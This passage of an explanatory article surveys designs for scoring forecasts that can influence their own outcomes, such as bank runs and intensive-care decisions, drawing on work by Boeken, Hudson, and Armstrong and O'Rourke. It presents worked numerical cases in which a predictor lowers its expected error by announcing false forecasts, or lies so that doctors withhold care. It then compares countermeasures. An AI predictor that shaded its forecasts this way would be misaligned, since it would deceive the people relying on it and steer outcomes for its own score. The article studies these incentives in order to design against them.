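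In one example from Boeken and colleagues, officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid cases is above 50%. There will certainly be many cases without distancing and few with it, so every unconditional forecast is wrong. A conditional forecast can be right by giving the outcome with and without distancing. Boeken and colleagues prove that if a designer knows only which variables can affect which others, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the variables it conditions on separate the forecast from the outcome.

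It is hard to find variables that separate the forecast from the outcome and still leave a useful question. In the intensive care example, conditioning on extra care is enough only if the forecast affects the outcome in no other way. If nurses also watch patients more closely after a high forecast, the designer must condition on the nurses' attention too. For a bank run, the designer would have to condition on how many depositors withdraw their money. A forecast of a run given that most depositors withdraw would be accurate, but almost useless to the newspaper's readers.

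Separation makes a correct forecast possible, but an ordinary scoring rule may still reward a false one, as the theorem behind the traffic-jam example showed. The paper's appendix gives a numerical example. An event has a 50% chance under action A and a 25% chance under action B. People choose B only if the forecast for A is at most 40% and the forecast for B is at least 40%. An honest predictor leads them to choose A and has an expected squared error of 0.25. A predictor that announces 40% for both leads them to choose B and has an expected squared error of 0.21, although its forecast for B is 15 points too high. If people choose at random one-third of the time and otherwise follow this rule, the false forecasts still have a lower expected error, 0.22 compared with 0.24 for honest ones.

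#### Paying for good results

Boeken and colleagues' first solution is to reward the predictor for how well things turn out for the decision-maker, plus a smaller amount for accuracy. In the intensive care example, suppose the predictor receives 1 point if the patient survives, plus up to 0.5 for accuracy, calculated as 0.5 × (1 − squared error). An honest predictor leads the doctors to give extra care, and its expected score is 0.80 for survival plus 0.42 for accuracy, or 1.22. If the predictor lies so that doctors withhold care, its expected score is 0.10 + 0.455, or about 0.56.

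This works because extra care raises the chance of survival by 70 percentage points, which is more than the accuracy reward could offset. The designer must know that the values of any two actions' results differ by more than the maximum accuracy reward. The predictor can still raise its score by influencing the outcome, but now it does so by leading to results the designer values, so the designer has to specify those values correctly. Hudson adds that the method can fail if the outcome changes the decision-maker's values or their ability to report them.

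#### Charging only for the error

The second solution removes the reward for predictability by estimating the gap between the forecast and the actual probability. This requires several cases with the same forecast. If an event happens in a fraction r of n cases after a forecast of p, the estimated penalty is

(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

The second part corrects for chance variation in a small sample. With two cases, the formula simplifies to (y₁ − p)(y₂ − p), where each y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the cases are independent, the expected penalty is (q − p)², where q is the event's actual probability. A correct forecast therefore has an expected penalty of zero, however uncertain the outcome.

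If the newspaper could apply this penalty to a group of similar banks, the self-fulfilling forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all have the same expected penalty. Announcing 100% would bring an expected penalty of about 0.003, because the actual probability would be 94.6%. The predictor would no longer have a reason to prefer a predictable bank, but it wouldn't have one to avoid a panic either.

For conditional forecasts, the penalty does not apply to lies about actions that nobody takes. In the intensive care example, the honest predictor and the one whose lie gets care withheld would both expect a penalty of zero, so a predictor no longer gains by lying but loses nothing by it either.

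Independence may be hard to achieve. If a run on one bank always starts a run on the other, y₁ and y₂ are always equal, and the formula for two cases becomes the ordinary squared error, so the predictor again gains from predictability. One-off events, such as a particular election, have no second case.

### How do the designs compare?

| Design | Can influence still raise the score? | What it assumes | Main cost |
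|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | No, while hidden forecasts stay hidden | An unpredictable lottery, shared by all predictors that people consult | Lost warnings, and forecasts of a world without the forecast |
| Zero-sum scoring of conditional forecasts | Not under the theorem's assumptions, but possibly if one predictor knows more | Equal knowledge, a complete list of actions and a decision-maker who follows the rule | At least two predictors, and little protection against shared lies |
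| Payment for results and accuracy | Yes, in the direction the designer chose | Separating variables and large differences between the results of actions | The designer must specify what counts as a good result |
| Penalty for estimated error | Not by making a correct forecast's outcome more predictable | A correct forecast exists, and independent cases share the same forecast | Unsuitable for one-off events |

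The published tests of these designs all use toy settings. Armstrong and O'Rourke used fictional companies, and Hudson used randomly generated probabilities. Boeken and colleagues simulated between 2 and 46 cases to check their error estimate, but did not train a predictor to respond to it. Developers already train large forecasting models on settled questions, which resembles the counterfactual oracle but lacks the lottery that would make a model give the same forecast whether or not anyone was going to read it. In a discussion of *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson doubts that training only on outcomes a forecast can't affect will produce the right incentives for outcomes it can affect.

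The counterfactual oracle is the easiest of these designs to apply to a public forecast of a single bank run. Using a separating variable is harder because the only obvious one is the depositors' own behaviour, and using other banks as comparison cases is harder because runs can spread. But the oracle would require the newspaper to withhold some forecasts at random, and readers would have to understand that the printed number was the estimated risk of a run if nobody had read the forecast.
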